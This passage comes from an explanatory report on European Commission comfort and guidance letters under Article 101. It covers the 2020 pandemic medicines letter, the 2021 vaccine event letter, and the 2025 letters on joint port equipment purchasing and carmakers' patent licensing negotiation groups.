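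A letter does not prevent claims for damages either. The notice does not mention them, but this follows because a letter does not bind national courts or affect the rights of third parties. A shop that believed the shared lorry had made its milk more expensive could sue the dairies the day after the letter was published. The dairies could show the court the Commission's reasoning, but the usual burdens of proof would apply. If they lost, they might owe compensation, whatever the Commission had promised about fines.

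Companies cannot always predict which country's courts will hear such a claim. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a claimant can sue a parent company and its subsidiary together where either is domiciled, if the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's business. If the parent owns all or nearly all of the shares, the courts presume that influence unless the company disproves it. A claimant suing an international group can therefore sometimes choose between courts in several member states, none of which has to follow the letter.

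A letter has no legal force outside the EU. It concerns only Articles 101 and 102, and countries such as Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States enforce their own competition laws. If one of the dairies also delivered to Swiss shops, the two would also need advice on Swiss law. The Swiss authority might find the Commission's reasoning persuasive, but it could also learn about the arrangement from the published letter.

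### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

On 10 July 2025, the day after it issued the two letters, the Commission began revising Regulation 1/2003. A revision could in theory give applicants a right to an answer or make letters binding on national authorities, but there is little sign that the Commission is considering either change.

The revision follows an evaluation that ran from March 2022 to 2024. According to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, a supporting study drew on more than 250 interviews with outside lawyers and in-house counsel. The evaluation found that the regulation had largely achieved its aims but that some of the Commission's tools were out of date or slow. The methods for gathering evidence dated from a time when companies kept their records on paper. Urgent interim orders were hard to use, and giving companies access to case files took a lot of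 staff time. The main findings listed in the Commission's report on 2025 include no problem with informal guidance, and guidance was not among the topics for its December 2025 workshop.

The Commission wants to avoid unnecessary parallel investigations by itself and national authorities, and to improve how EU and national competition laws work together. Closer coordination might make a national authority less likely to pursue an agreement that the Commission had already cleared informally, even if the letter remained non-binding.

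The revision appears to have missed its target of the third quarter of 2026, the indicative date given in the European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), the call for evidence that opened the process. By April 2026 the Commission had published its consultation results but no proposal, and none appears to have followed by early December. MLex reported that, on the original timetable, the Commission expected to consult the European Parliament in late 2026 and to have the member states' agreement from 2027 onwards. Until the new rules take effect, the procedure and protection in the 2022 notice continue to apply, unless the Commission amends the notice.

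## The 2020 comfort letter to Medicines for Europe

On 8 April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the Commission told competing drug makers that they could plan the production of intensive-care medicines together. Their trade association, Medicines for Europe, had asked only two days earlier. The Commission replied with a comfort letter, which it had stopped using after 2004, and relied on emergency rules that it has since withdrawn. The letter's conditions are still informative because the Commission accepted much closer coordination than competitors can normally risk and specified what they had to do in return.

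### What the manufacturers asked for

Medicines for Europe mainly represents makers of generic medicines, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Its members supplied 67% of the medicines dispensed in Europe, according to the group's *Supply of essential Intensive Care Unit (ICU) medicines* (2020).

Patients on ventilators need large amounts of sedatives, strong painkillers and neuromuscular blockers, which relax the muscles. *Lessons learned from COVID-19* (Medicines for Europe, 2020) reports that in March 2020 Italian hospitals were using these medicines faster than local suppliers could replace them. *Coronavirus medicines supplies* (Pinsent Masons, a law firm, 2020) cites an estimate that French hospitals would need three to four years' worth of stock. No manufacturer knew how much Europe as a whole would need. The Commission feared that hospitals and distributors would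 misjudge their needs and place large precautionary orders, worsening the shortages.

The association described a plan with several steps, which the European Commission summarised in its *Comfort letter* (2020). The manufacturers would:

- build a model of demand for the medicines
- identify how much they could produce and how much they had in stock
- adapt or reallocate production and stocks to match demand, for instance by switching a factory to a particular medicine
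- supply one another with active ingredients where necessary
- possibly coordinate distribution as well.

The companies would adjust these arrangements as shortages and surpluses appeared. Dedicating a factory to one medicine can raise output because workers do not have to stop and clean the machinery between products. But if each company chose alone, they might all pick the same medicine and leave another in short supply.

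### Why this would normally be a serious problem

Article 101 lists limiting or controlling production as an example of prohibited conduct. Competitors that decide together which factory makes which medicine are controlling production, even if total output rises. If two dairies agreed that one would make all the butter and the other all the yoghurt, they might produce more of both, but a shop unhappy with the price of butter could no longer switch to the other dairy.

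Exchanging information on capacity and stock levels, which is commercially sensitive, carries its own risk, because a manufacturer that knows its rivals have nothing left to sell can charge a hospital more. Medicines for Europe's *Lessons learned from COVID-19* (2022) reports that between 70% and 90% of intensive-care medicines were off-patent, so hospitals would have had few alternatives outside the group.

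The Commission did not dispute any of this. In its *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020), adopted on the day of the letter, it called such exchanges and coordination "in normal circumstances problematic". *EC offers antitrust reassurances to generic drugmakers cooperating on shortages* (Brennan, 2020) quotes the Commission describing the coordination more bluntly, as "contrary to antitrust rules in normal circumstances".

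Part of the plan was much less risky, however. A trade association or independent adviser could model demand in each country, add up the companies' capacity and identify medicines at risk of shortage. It could then ask each company separately whether it could fill a gap. The Commission wrote that this raised no concerns as long as no company's individual figures reached its competitors, and it cited its ordinary guidelines on cooperation between competitors rather than the emergency. The manufacturers could probably have done this in any year, and they needed the letter mainly for the next step, deciding together who should produce what.

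### What the Commission relied on

The Commission itself had asked for the cooperation. On 2 April two of its members, Stella Kyriakides and Thierry Breton, called on drug makers to raise production capacity and work together to meet demand. The Commission's health department also asked companies to discuss the plan, and the Commission promised to provide a forum for the discussions and steer them.

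Medicines for Europe started the project at the end of March to follow up on a request from Kyriakides, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Summary on discussion of ICU project* (2020). Official encouragement did not settle the legal question. It was one relevant factor under the framework, and the Commission used the words "is allowed" only for cooperation in response to an "imperative request" from public authorities. An appeal to work together seems to fall short of such a request.

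The Commission also relied on the plan's purpose, which was to produce more of certain medicines quickly, and on the acute risk of shortages, which it had identified with the agency's support. It accepted the association's claim that the cooperation was necessary to achieve this most efficiently. The Commission replied two days after the submission, so it can hardly have tested that claim in depth, although it had also received explanations before the formal request.

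These reasons match the framework's three conditions for close coordination, which had to be objectively necessary to increase output and so address a shortage, temporary, and limited to what was strictly necessary. The conditions resemble parts of Article 101(3), but the Commission did not work through that exemption. It wrote in the framework that coordination meeting the conditions would either be unproblematic under competition law or would not be an enforcement priority. The first is a view of the law, while the second is only a decision about how to use the Commission's staff. In the letter, the Commission chose the more reassuring wording, that the cooperation did "not raise concerns under Article 101", but did not explain which part of the article led to that result.

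### The safeguards

One of the four safeguards the association accepted was that the cooperation had to be open to any manufacturer that wanted to take part, so the group could not keep its forecasts or scarce ingredients from outsiders. The association made its request on behalf of current and future participants, so a company that joined late was in a clearer position than it would be under the 2022 notice, where the promise on fines covers only applicants.

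The participants had to keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of any agreement they made with each other. Pinsent Masons reported that the minutes also went to the Commission. Officials could check these records if they later suspected that the companies had gone too far.

The limits on sharing information were the most detailed. Manufacturers could exchange confidential business information only where this was indispensable to the plan. The association or an outside firm would collect each company's figures and pass on only the totals. Totals can show that Europe is short of a sedative, but they are not enough to decide which factory should switch to making it. The Commission therefore offered its own "controlled forum" for discussions that required sensitive details. According to Pinsent Masons, companies could share unaggregated figures only in this forum, and participants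 had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The cooperation also had to end once the risk of shortages was over, including the risk from a possible second wave of infections. The Commission did not set an end date but reserved the right to tell the association when the risk had passed.

The letter did not cover any discussion of prices, or coordination on anything else that was not strictly necessary. Participants also could not raise their own prices by more than higher costs might justify. This limit went further than a ban on price fixing, because it applied even to a company that set its prices alone. It had a similar effect to the Article 101(3) condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, since hospitals would get more medicine without paying a scarcity premium.

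### The legal basis

The European Commission issued the letter under the Temporary Framework, which allowed it to write one at its own discretion if a specific project was urgent. It explained in a footnote that, although companies normally assess their own compliance, it had decided "exceptionally" to give comfort on urgent pandemic projects. It did not use the 2004 notice, and the 2022 notice did not yet exist, so the request did not have to meet the conditions of either.

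The letter reversed the Commission's earlier position. After self-assessment began in 2004, the Commission had said there was "no place any more" for comfort letters, according to Bristows' *European Commission resurrects comfort letters to combat COVID-19*. *COVID-19*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, called the letter the first the Commission had published in almost 20 years. Other companies could not read it until 29 April, three weeks after Medicines for Europe received it.

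The Commission had been stricter during the financial crisis. Monti (2020) recalls that it had no sympathy then for troubled companies that wanted to restrict competition, and that Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner at the time, spoke of "tough love". The kind of crisis probably partly explains the difference. Companies that cannot sell their goods have reason to agree to produce less, but in 2020 the drug makers had more orders than they could fill.

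In some respects the letter offered less protection than a guidance letter does today, because the Commission made no promise about fines and did not mention claims for damages. But the Commission had consulted the national competition authorities before replying. On 23 March, it and the authorities had also jointly declared that they would not actively intervene against necessary and temporary measures to avoid shortages (European Commission, 2024). That did not bind a court, but it made a national investigation of the project unlikely.

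### How the cooperation worked in practice

Medicines for Europe and its member Accord Healthcare hired the consulting firm A.T. Kearney to run the project in April and May. They invited companies outside the association to take part. EFPIA, the federation of research-based drug makers, supported the project.

The consultants estimated each country's weekly need for 17 injectable medicines. They based the estimates on reported deaths and a few assumptions, for example that 75% of coronavirus patients in intensive care needed a ventilator and stayed on it for 14 days. Companies were to tell the consultants how many kilograms of each active ingredient they could produce over the next two months. By 22 April the association had asked 90 companies for such information.

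The consultants presented the model that day to a European steering group on medicine shortages. According to the European Medicines Agency, officials from the national medicines agencies found it simplistic because it ignored regional outbreaks and used averages. Patients in Denmark, for instance, spent about three weeks on a ventilator, while some in the United Kingdom spent only one. The model also could not anticipate new waves of infection after lockdowns ended.

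The consultants needed the officials' own demand figures to correct the model, but the officials were reluctant to provide them. The figures were confidential and could help the companies with marketing, and handing them over might look like passing a public responsibility to industry. The Commission suggested using the forecasts alongside national requests until something better was available. A week later, the heads of the national agencies agreed to gather more information about the project, as the European Medicines Agency reported in *EU actions to support availability of medicines during COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). They later discussed the forecasting models that some countries already had, and planned to consider joint principles for a demand model. The letter had removed a legal obstacle to cooperation between the companies, but it did not entitle them to data that only governments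 held.

The project produced a report dated 12 June, Medicines for Europe's *COVID-19 "Round 2"* (2020), which compared supply with demand under twelve scenarios. It concluded that shortages were unlikely over the summer but a real possibility in October and November, especially for neuromuscular blockers. In the middle scenario, about 66,000 new patients would need intensive care in those two months. Few manufacturers reported serious problems obtaining active ingredients.

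It is harder to tell whether the cooperation increased supply. Medicines for Europe called the project "successful in increasing supply", and Pinsent Masons reported that companies had raised production by as much as 260% in some cases. But the association was judging its own work, and a company with a surge in orders would have expanded production anyway. Neither source separates the effect of cooperation from that of higher demand. The public accounts describe forecasting and data collection in some detail, but none appears to document competitors dividing up production or supplying one another with ingredients, the steps for which they most needed the letter.

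By late June, Medicines for Europe openly disagreed with the Commission over how to prepare for a second wave. In its letter to Kyriakides and national health ministers, *Call for tenders SANTE/2020/C3/29 for the supply of medicinal products* (2020), it strongly opposed a joint tender for intensive-care medicines. One of its main complaints was that there was no commitment to buy particular volumes, so companies did not know how much capacity to set aside.

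### The second pandemic letter

The Commission issued one more comfort letter under the framework, on 25 March 2021. The letter and the Commission's *Antitrust rules and coronavirus* page both give that date, although Hausfeld's *The European Commission's comfort letters* gives 26 March. The recipients were Ecorys and Sociedade Portuguesa de Inovação, two consultancies organising an online event for the Commission on 29 and 31 March. At the event, vaccine developers could look for suppliers of raw materials and spare production capacity. More than 300 companies from 25 member states took part, according to the Commission's *Daily News 29 / 03 / 2021* (2021).

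Most of these companies were at different levels of the supply chain, but some competed directly. They would meet privately in slots of 20 minutes, and neither the organisers nor other participants could listen in. The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021) therefore contains stricter rules on information than the first letter:

- In any meeting, companies could share only the confidential information that was indispensable for solving supply problems.
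- Direct competitors could not share confidential information about competing products at all, including prices, costs, sales and expansion plans, and had to record the topics they discussed.
- If competitors thought such an exchange was indispensable after all, they had to contact the Commission at least 24 hours beforehand.
- The organisers had to keep a record of which companies had met and show it to the Commission on request.

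The letter covered only the event itself. If two companies agreed there to produce a vaccine together, they had to assess that agreement themselves or ask the Commission again. The letter to the drug makers, by contrast, had covered continuing cooperation, but under the Commission's supervision.

### Influence on the 2022 notice and value as a precedent

The pandemic letters probably contributed to the 2022 revision, but the evidence is indirect. Steinvorth infers the connection from the sequence of events, while the Commission gave other reasons in its call for evidence. The clearest official link is that the new notice took over the framework's role in supply crises. The letters had shown that the Commission could answer a specific question quickly and attach conditions. They do not seem to have prompted many requests for approval, since the Commission issued only two letters in two and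 a half years.

A company would have difficulty relying on the 2020 letter today. The Commission limited its conclusion to "the present exceptional circumstances", and the activities covered by both letters have ended. The Commission also gave little legal reasoning, so it is hard to tell which elements were essential. A group with the same safeguards might have received a different answer without an official request, or if the Commission had not steered its discussions.

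The safeguards are easier to reuse. Open membership, written records, an independent party that collects figures and returns only totals, and a ban on discussing prices all reduce the risk to competition in ordinary times as well. But they cannot make up for a different purpose. The European Commission wrote in its 2024 report that the cooperation had appeared justifiable because of these safeguards and because the companies aimed "jointly to increase rather than to decrease output". Competitors that plan to produce less, or to bring products to market later, cannot rely on that second reason.

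## The 2025 letter to APM Terminals on electric port equipment

On 9 July 2025 the Commission told APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk shipping group, that it could buy battery-electric vehicles jointly with competing operators, on condition that they limited how much they bought together and what they told each other. Unlike the drug makers in 2020, the operators faced no emergency, so they needed an answer under the ordinary rules. The Commission released a public version of the letter on 3 September, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025). MLex and several law firms call it a comfort letter, but the Commission issued it as a guidance letter under the 2022 notice.

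### Why operators kept buying diesel

Many container terminals use straddle carriers, tall vehicles that drive over a container, lift it between their legs and stack it. Shuttle carriers are a lower version used mostly to move containers between the quay and the storage yard. Most European ports still run both on diesel. According to the European Commission's report on 2025, this is because battery-electric carriers cost more and charging equipment from different suppliers is not compatible.

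Charging adds to the cost, because an operator that installs one maker's chargers may have to keep buying that maker's carriers or pay for a second set. Operators therefore have reason to wait for the industry to settle on a common design. But while they wait, makers receive few orders and cannot lower their prices. A&L Goodbody describes the fragmented market and high upfront costs as market failures that hold back greener equipment across the industry.

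Port companies were already working together on electric equipment through the Zero Emission Port Alliance, founded in 2023, which brings together port operators, port authorities and equipment makers. To mark its first anniversary, the alliance published reports on demand for electric equipment, voluntary design standards and power supply in ports, according to APM Terminals' *ZEPA releases key findings on demand, design and infrastructure strategies*. It is unclear whether the purchasing plan grew out of the alliance. The reports suggest that companies felt able to publish voluntary standards without a guidance letter, but buying equipment together carried more legal risk.

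### What the operators planned

APM Terminals and several other European operators proposed to pool part of their future demand for electric carriers and to agree on minimum technical specifications. Pooling would lower their costs and give suppliers reliable forecasts. If a manufacturer has to spend €20 million to develop an electric carrier, for example, that adds €1 million to the cost of each vehicle if it gets 20 orders, but only €200,000 if it gets 100.

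The specifications were meant to make charging equipment interoperable. If every carrier could use the same charger, an operator could buy its first vehicles from one maker and the next from another. The two parts of the plan probably also support each other, since makers have more reason to adopt a common specification if a large order depends on it.

### How the conditions answer the risks

The most direct risk is to the suppliers. If the operators together bought most of the carriers sold in Europe, a maker that lost their joint order might have few other customers, so it might accept a price too low to pay for developing its next model. The operators would then have fewer makers to choose from.

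The Commission therefore required a cap on the volume the operators pool. That volume must be small enough that it "does not give rise to anti-competitive effects vis-à-vis suppliers". The Commission gave no figure in its summary of the letter. Freshfields points out that there is no market-share limit, whereas the carmakers' group may not exceed 15% of demand.

A cap on the volume bought jointly can allow a much larger group than a limit on the members' combined market share. Suppose European terminals order 200 carriers a year and the group's operators buy 120 of them, or 60%. A 15% limit on combined share would rule the group out. Under a volume cap, all the operators could take part if they bought 30 carriers together and the other 90 separately. Makers would still compete for the 170 orders outside the pool.

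However, the result depends on which orders count as the market. If only 40 of those 200 carriers were electric, a pool of 30 would cover three quarters of the demand for electric ones. Whether that is a problem depends on how easily makers could switch between electric and diesel carriers. Another group copying the plan would have to work this out for its own market.

The operators must also remain free to buy carriers independently. An operator that needs vehicles sooner or gets a better offer can buy outside the joint order, and a maker that loses the joint order can still approach each operator. This freedom also makes it harder to use the group to organize a boycott. De Brauw notes that a joint purchasing arrangement can include an agreement to stop buying from certain suppliers, for instance because their products are not sustainable. In its summary, the Commission did not mention any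 promise by the port operators to give up diesel carriers.

A less obvious risk is to the operators' customers, the shipping lines. Terminals compete for their business, both within a port and between neighbouring ports. If rival terminals paid the same price for the same equipment, they would be less able to undercut each other, and each could estimate the others' costs more accurately. The Commission takes competition between terminals seriously, and in December 2025 it opened an in-depth investigation into the purchase of a Barcelona terminal by the shipping group MSC and another company because it was concerned that prices there might rise or quality fall.

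This matters more if the carriers make up a large share of a terminal's costs. Terminals also pay for land, labour and cranes, which the plan does not cover. The cap and the freedom to buy independently both help, because each operator will still buy part of its fleet through separate deals.

Purchasing plans are also commercially sensitive. An operator that wants 30 extra carriers for 2028 is probably about to expand. A rival that knows this might postpone its own expansion, or see no need to cut prices before the new capacity opens. The Commission therefore allowed the operators to exchange sensitive information only as far as their cooperation objectively requires.

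The Commission was stricter with the carmakers, who may not exchange any commercially sensitive information among themselves, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2025). The difference may be that the port operators are ordering jointly, so someone has to combine their volumes and delivery dates. An independent party could do this and return only totals, as the consultants did for the drug makers, but the Commission did not list this among its main conditions for the port operators.

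None of the three conditions deals directly with the technical specifications, although a group of large buyers could write them around one maker's design and shut out the rest. The word "minimum" gives some protection, because a maker can offer more than the specifications require. The freedom to buy independently gives more protection, provided that it covers carriers that do not meet the specifications.

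The list of conditions is not exhaustive, since the Commission introduced it with "in particular". According to Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*, the Commission also stressed that the environmental goals were credible and quantifiable and that any operator could join on fair terms. The Commission mentioned neither point in its summary, so it is uncertain how much its conclusion depended on them.

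### The role of lower emissions

The operators wanted to cut carbon dioxide emissions, but the Commission's wording suggests that it approved their plan because it saw no restriction of competition, not because of that benefit. If the cap prevents harmful effects on suppliers, and the other conditions prevent harm elsewhere, the operators do not need the exemption in Article 101(3), and the Commission does not have to weigh lower emissions against any loss of competition.

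This limits what other companies can learn from the letter. A group whose agreement restricts competition but is expected to bring large benefits for society would need to know how the Commission measures those benefits and whether consumers receive a fair share of them. The port plan was a poor test of those questions because the operators could achieve their aim with little restriction.

The Commission can allow more cooperation when the law gives sustainability more weight. The week after the letter, on 15 July 2025, it approved an agreement between French producers of sustainable wine and their buyers on indicative prices for bulk sales. According to De Brauw, the prices cover production costs plus a margin of up to 20% of those costs. Price agreements between competitors are normally a serious breach of competition law, but a special rule for agriculture exempts restrictions that are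 indispensable to a sustainability standard higher than the law requires.

Port operators have no such rule. *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance*, on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, explains that under the Horizontal Guidelines the Commission treats an agreement to fix the price of a more sustainable product as a restriction by object. The Commission takes the same view of competitors that agree to pass on the extra cost of a sustainability standard to their customers. The operators could therefore share the savings from a joint order, but they could not agree on a "green surcharge" for shipping lines.

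### What was novel about the plan

The plan did not obviously meet the novelty test, because the Horizontal Guidelines already covered joint purchasing, technical standards and sustainability agreements. The chapter on sustainability agreements applies to any cooperation between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective, "irrespective of the form of the cooperation", so it covered a purchasing group for cleaner vehicles. On a strict reading of the test, the Commission could have told the operators to consult those chapters and assess the plan themselves.

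The Commission explained that the carmakers' group was a new form of cooperation. But its summary of the port letter covers only the operators' problem, their aims and the conditions, so readers must partly infer why the Commission treated the operators' question as novel.

The most likely reason is that the Commission had never applied its sustainability chapter to a real agreement. The chapter's test for restrictions by object, as paraphrased by the Kluwer blog, is whether the sustainability objective raises reasonable doubt that the agreement is sufficiently harmful. According to the blog, advisers could work with this test and use it to reassure many clients. But without a decided case to compare a client's plan with, they might still not know how much doubt is enough.

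The plan also combined pooled demand with technical specifications, which the guidelines treat separately. An adviser could look up the rules on each but might not know whether a large joint order makes a voluntary specification compulsory in practice. Few ports had bought the equipment the operators wanted, so past sales were a weak guide to market share.

Policy may also have mattered. Van Bael & Bellis conclude from the letters that the Commission is willing to use its little-used power to give guidance where an agreement advances the EU's strategic objectives, such as sustainability and industrial policy. Under the 2022 notice, such objectives count in the interest test and should not affect novelty, but officials who want to answer a request may be quicker to find that the existing guidance is insufficient. According to A&L Goodbody, the Commission had signalled around the time of the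 notice that it would use guidance letters particularly for sustainability agreements that support the European Green Deal, its programme for a climate-neutral economy.

The letter is therefore less encouraging for companies in fields where the Commission has published no such invitation. They would do better to identify a specific question that the guidelines leave open than to rely on being first.

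### Five years, within the European Economic Area

The guidance is valid for five years, presumably until July 2030, and only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The time limit suits a plan meant to start a new market. If most new carriers are electric by 2030, manufacturers will no longer need a joint order to justify production, and pooling orders might do more harm than good. The operators will have to reassess their agreement when the guidance expires.

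The territorial limit matters because large operators run terminals on several continents. A joint order that included terminals in Britain or the United States would go beyond the letter. In Britain the operators might get a sympathetic hearing, since the competition authority there has given positive guidance on a shared platform for sustainability data in the building materials sector. De Brauw warns that authorities elsewhere may treat a similar project as a "climate cartel", and gives two examples from August 2025:

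- In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ended an investigation into four truck makers that had agreed with a Californian regulator to move to zero-emission vehicles. The makers had to dismantle the partnership and promise to avoid similar ones.
- In Brazil, the competition authority opened a cartel investigation into soybean traders that had agreed not to buy soy from parts of the Amazon deforested after 2008. It later suspended the agreement while it investigated.

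Both agreements went further than the port plan. The truck makers had committed to abandoning combustion engines and could monitor each other's compliance. The soybean traders refused to buy from certain suppliers at all and exchanged data on prices and volumes. The port operators' freedom to buy independently would help them distinguish their plan from these agreements, though an American or Brazilian authority would not have to give that freedom the same weight.

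### Reactions to the letter

Law firms mostly welcomed the letter. Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission Issues Informal Guidance On A Sustainability Agreement* called it a significant development that offered companies practical reassurance. Steptoe saw it as a sign that the Commission wants to be a partner for businesses as well as a watchdog. The firms' enthusiasm is unsurprising, since they advise companies that might request such letters.

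Steptoe also wrote that the Commission will not investigate as long as circumstances do not change, which overstates the protection under the 2022 notice.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a joint order under the plan, so it is too early to judge whether the cap leaves the operators enough volume to bring prices down, or whether makers have adopted the common specification.

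## The 2025 letter to carmakers on joint patent licensing

On 9 July 2025, the Commission told BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the supplier thyssenkrupp that they could negotiate certain patent licences as a group, subject to four conditions. The letter drew far more criticism than the port letter issued the same day. Patent owners fear that such groups will force down their earnings, and a senior official at the US Department of Justice has called such groups illegal buyers' cartels. The Commission has stood by its view and has since published general guidelines on the subject.

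### The plan to negotiate as a group

A standard essential patent covers an invention that a product must use to comply with a technical standard such as 5G or Wi-Fi. Its owner usually has to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, but owners and manufacturers often go to court over what those terms should be.

Connecting a car to a mobile network involves thousands of these patents, which belong to many owners. Members of a licensing negotiation group negotiate with the owners together, then each sign their own licences. If four companies each negotiate with 30 owners, that makes 120 negotiations, while a group acting for all four needs only 30. According to Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025), the carmakers expected lower costs and fewer lawsuits, and wanted their suppliers to be able to take part.

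Joint negotiation saves less if the patent owners have already combined their patents in a pool, which sells one licence covering all the patents. A group of four companies negotiating with a pool replaces only four negotiations with one. Most of the car industry already has licences from one such pool, Avanci, according to the patent news site ip fray (*EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group*, 2025).

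The Commission handled the request as case AT.40979. It announced its conclusion in a July press release and published the full letter on 3 September, as MLex reported in *Car industry sees full EU antitrust guidance on patent-licensing group* (2025).

### Germany's earlier clearance

The companies had first approached the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. In June 2024 it announced in *BMW, Mercedes, Thyssenkrupp and VW can negotiate jointly* (2024) that it would "tolerate" the group. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that it was examining cooperation between licensees for the first time.

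The authority looked at the markets where the companies obtain licences and those where they sell vehicles. It estimated that the group would account for less than 15% of demand for general mobile technology licences, even if other car industry companies joined, because phones and many other devices need them too. A joint purchasing arrangement below that level is in principle possible under the Horizontal Guidelines.

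The companies' market share did exceed 15% on some vehicle markets. The Bundeskartellamt still saw no significant risk that they would coordinate there, because these licences usually account for less than 1% of the cost of producing a vehicle. Carmakers that paid identical royalties would still differ in nearly all their other costs, so the shared cost would hardly help them align their prices.

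The authority's main conditions were much the same as those the Commission later set. The authority also required the companies to notify it before extending the group to technologies more specific to cars or making other significant changes, a duty that a guidance letter does not impose.

### Why the question was novel

The German clearance did not make the question less novel for the Commission, because only EU-level guidance counts in the novelty test. There was little such guidance. The Commission's 2014 guidelines on technology licensing did not mention negotiation groups, because none were known to exist at the time, as Cooley explains in *Europe's New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026).

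The Horizontal Guidelines had a chapter on joint purchasing, and the German authority had relied on it. In *Joint purchasing or buyer cartel?*, Bird & Bird objected that the authority had not dealt with any of the specifics of licensing and litigating these patents. A bottle maker can withhold its bottles from a customer who will not pay, but a patent owner may find that a manufacturer is already using its invention and that it has to sue. A patent owner can also license the same patent to any number of customers. Both features affect how much pressure a group of buyers can apply, so the companies had good reason to doubt that the ordinary purchasing rules answered their question.

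### Joint purchasing and buyers' cartels

In a buyers' cartel, customers coordinate how each of them will deal with a supplier, without negotiating with it as a group. If the two dairies buy bottles from the same glassworks, agree that neither will pay more than 20 cents a bottle, and then approach the glassworks separately, they have formed a buyers' cartel. The glassworks thinks they are independent customers and that one may offer more if the other refuses. If the dairies instead tell the glassworks that they are buying together and negotiate a single price, it knows they are acting jointly and can decline to negotiate with them that way.

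The Commission's technology transfer guidelines, *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted nine months after the letter, distinguish licensing groups from buyers' cartels, which restrict competition by object. A group that deals openly with patent owners and only negotiates licence terms generally does not restrict competition by object. It is less likely to be a buyers' cartel if it tells the owners which companies it is negotiating for. It should also have a written agreement, so that an authority can later check whether the members kept to it.

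Neither precaution guarantees that the group is lawful. The European Commission says a buyers' cartel need not be secret, and cites its 2003 decision on French beef, in which it punished a cartel that had at least begun fairly openly. A group can also restrict competition by object if its members use it to fix the prices of their own products or set out to exclude competitors from the market.

Delay is harder to classify. A carmaker can sell cars with a 5G connection while it is still negotiating a licence. Bristows' *A bump in the road?* reports that patent owners tend to see negotiation groups as potential buyers' cartels that encourage manufacturers to hold out together. Under the guidelines, manufacturers that coordinate a refusal or an unreasonable delay outside a genuine group are acting as a buyers' cartel. But if a group causes a temporary delay objectively linked to its joint negotiations,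 the Commission will generally treat the delay as part of the group's overall effects.

The Commission does not specify how long a temporary delay can last. Members that delay may also lose a defence in court. If a patent owner that has promised FRAND licences seeks an order to stop their sales, they may no longer be able to argue that the owner is abusing a dominant position.

### The 15% condition, with invented figures

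A group that does not restrict competition by object can still be unlawful because of its effects. The main concern is that buyers with enough joint power will push royalties so low that patent owners invest less in new technology. The Commission therefore looks at the group's share of demand for the licences, which can be much smaller than its share of car sales.

Suppose companies sell 300 million devices a year that need a 5G licence. Of these, 285 million are phones and other electronics, and 15 million are cars. Members of a negotiation group make 9 million of the cars. A licence costs €5 per electronic device and €20 per car.

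| Measure | Total | Group | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | 15 million | 9 million | 60% |
| Devices needing a 5G licence | 300 million | 9 million | 3% |
| 5G licence fees | €1,725 million | €180 million | About 10% |

The group sells most of the cars but is a fairly small customer for 5G patents. Its share of the licence fees depends heavily on price. If a car licence cost more than about €32, that share would exceed 15%, although the group's share of devices would still be 3%. The European Commission accepts calculations based on either volume or value, but does not explain which to prefer if the results differ.

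If the group instead negotiated over a standard that only cars use, phones would not be counted and the group's share would be 60% on any measure. Both authorities therefore restricted the carmakers to standards that are not specific to their industry.

Critics reject the market definition used in this calculation. Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in March 2026 that the right market for such a group is the relevant "field of use", according to ip fray's *U.S. deputy antitrust chief* (2026). For the carmakers, that would presumably mean licences for cars. ip fray had argued for the same market when it commented on the Commission's letter in 2025. Its reasons were that people keep cars for about 15 years but replace phones every few years, and that royalty rates differ between the two industries.

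The Commission asks what alternatives the patent owner would have if the price fell slightly but lastingly. This test does not clearly favour the broad market. A dairy that gets a poor offer for its butter can sell the butter to another shop, but a patent owner that gets a poor offer from carmakers cannot replace the lost income by selling more phone licences, because phone makers need licences anyway.

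That income makes it easier for the owner to refuse a bad offer, wait and go to court. Carmakers that need 5G also cannot switch to another technology to avoid paying. In the guidelines, the Commission treats this as a possible source of bargaining power for the owner. The 15% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how much an owner depends on the group, but a weaker measure of whether the group can lower the royalties for cars.

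### The four conditions

According to Noerr, the Commission considered the group likely to comply with EU competition law under these conditions:

- The group negotiates only over standards not developed specifically for the car industry, and its members account for no more than 15% of total demand on the licensing markets concerned.
- Other interested companies from the car industry can join, including suppliers.
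- Patent owners are free to refuse to negotiate with the group and can deal with each member separately.
- The members exchange no more information than licensing strictly requires, and no commercially sensitive information among themselves.

The first two conditions could conflict. With the figures above, a group that every carmaker joined would account for only 5% of the devices but about 17% of the licence fees. The German authority found no such problem for general mobile technology, even with future members from the industry. A group in another industry would have to check for this conflict before promising to admit everyone.

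Patent owners' freedom to refuse to negotiate with the group is probably their strongest protection. Because the group cannot make them negotiate, it has to offer something in return, such as a quick agreement with several manufacturers at once. But owners would lose this freedom in practice if all the members privately decided to ignore any owner that approached them separately. The owner could then reach those manufacturers only through the group, and the arrangement would resemble a boycott.

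The last condition is hard to meet in practice, because a group can hardly negotiate a royalty without knowing what its members are willing to pay. An independent manager could ask each member separately and then negotiate for all of them. In the guidelines, the Commission recommends such a manager as one possible safeguard. It also suggests "clean teams", which are small groups of staff who handle sensitive information and keep it from their colleagues.

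### Was the letter industrial policy?

When the Commission announced the letter, its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that companies pursuing the EU's strategic goals "should not be held back by uncertainty" about competition rules. She added that groups like this could help make the European car industry more competitive. ip fray took this as an admission that the Commission was using competition law as a tool of industrial policy. It also found the argument illogical, since a group open to all carmakers gives European ones no advantage over the others.

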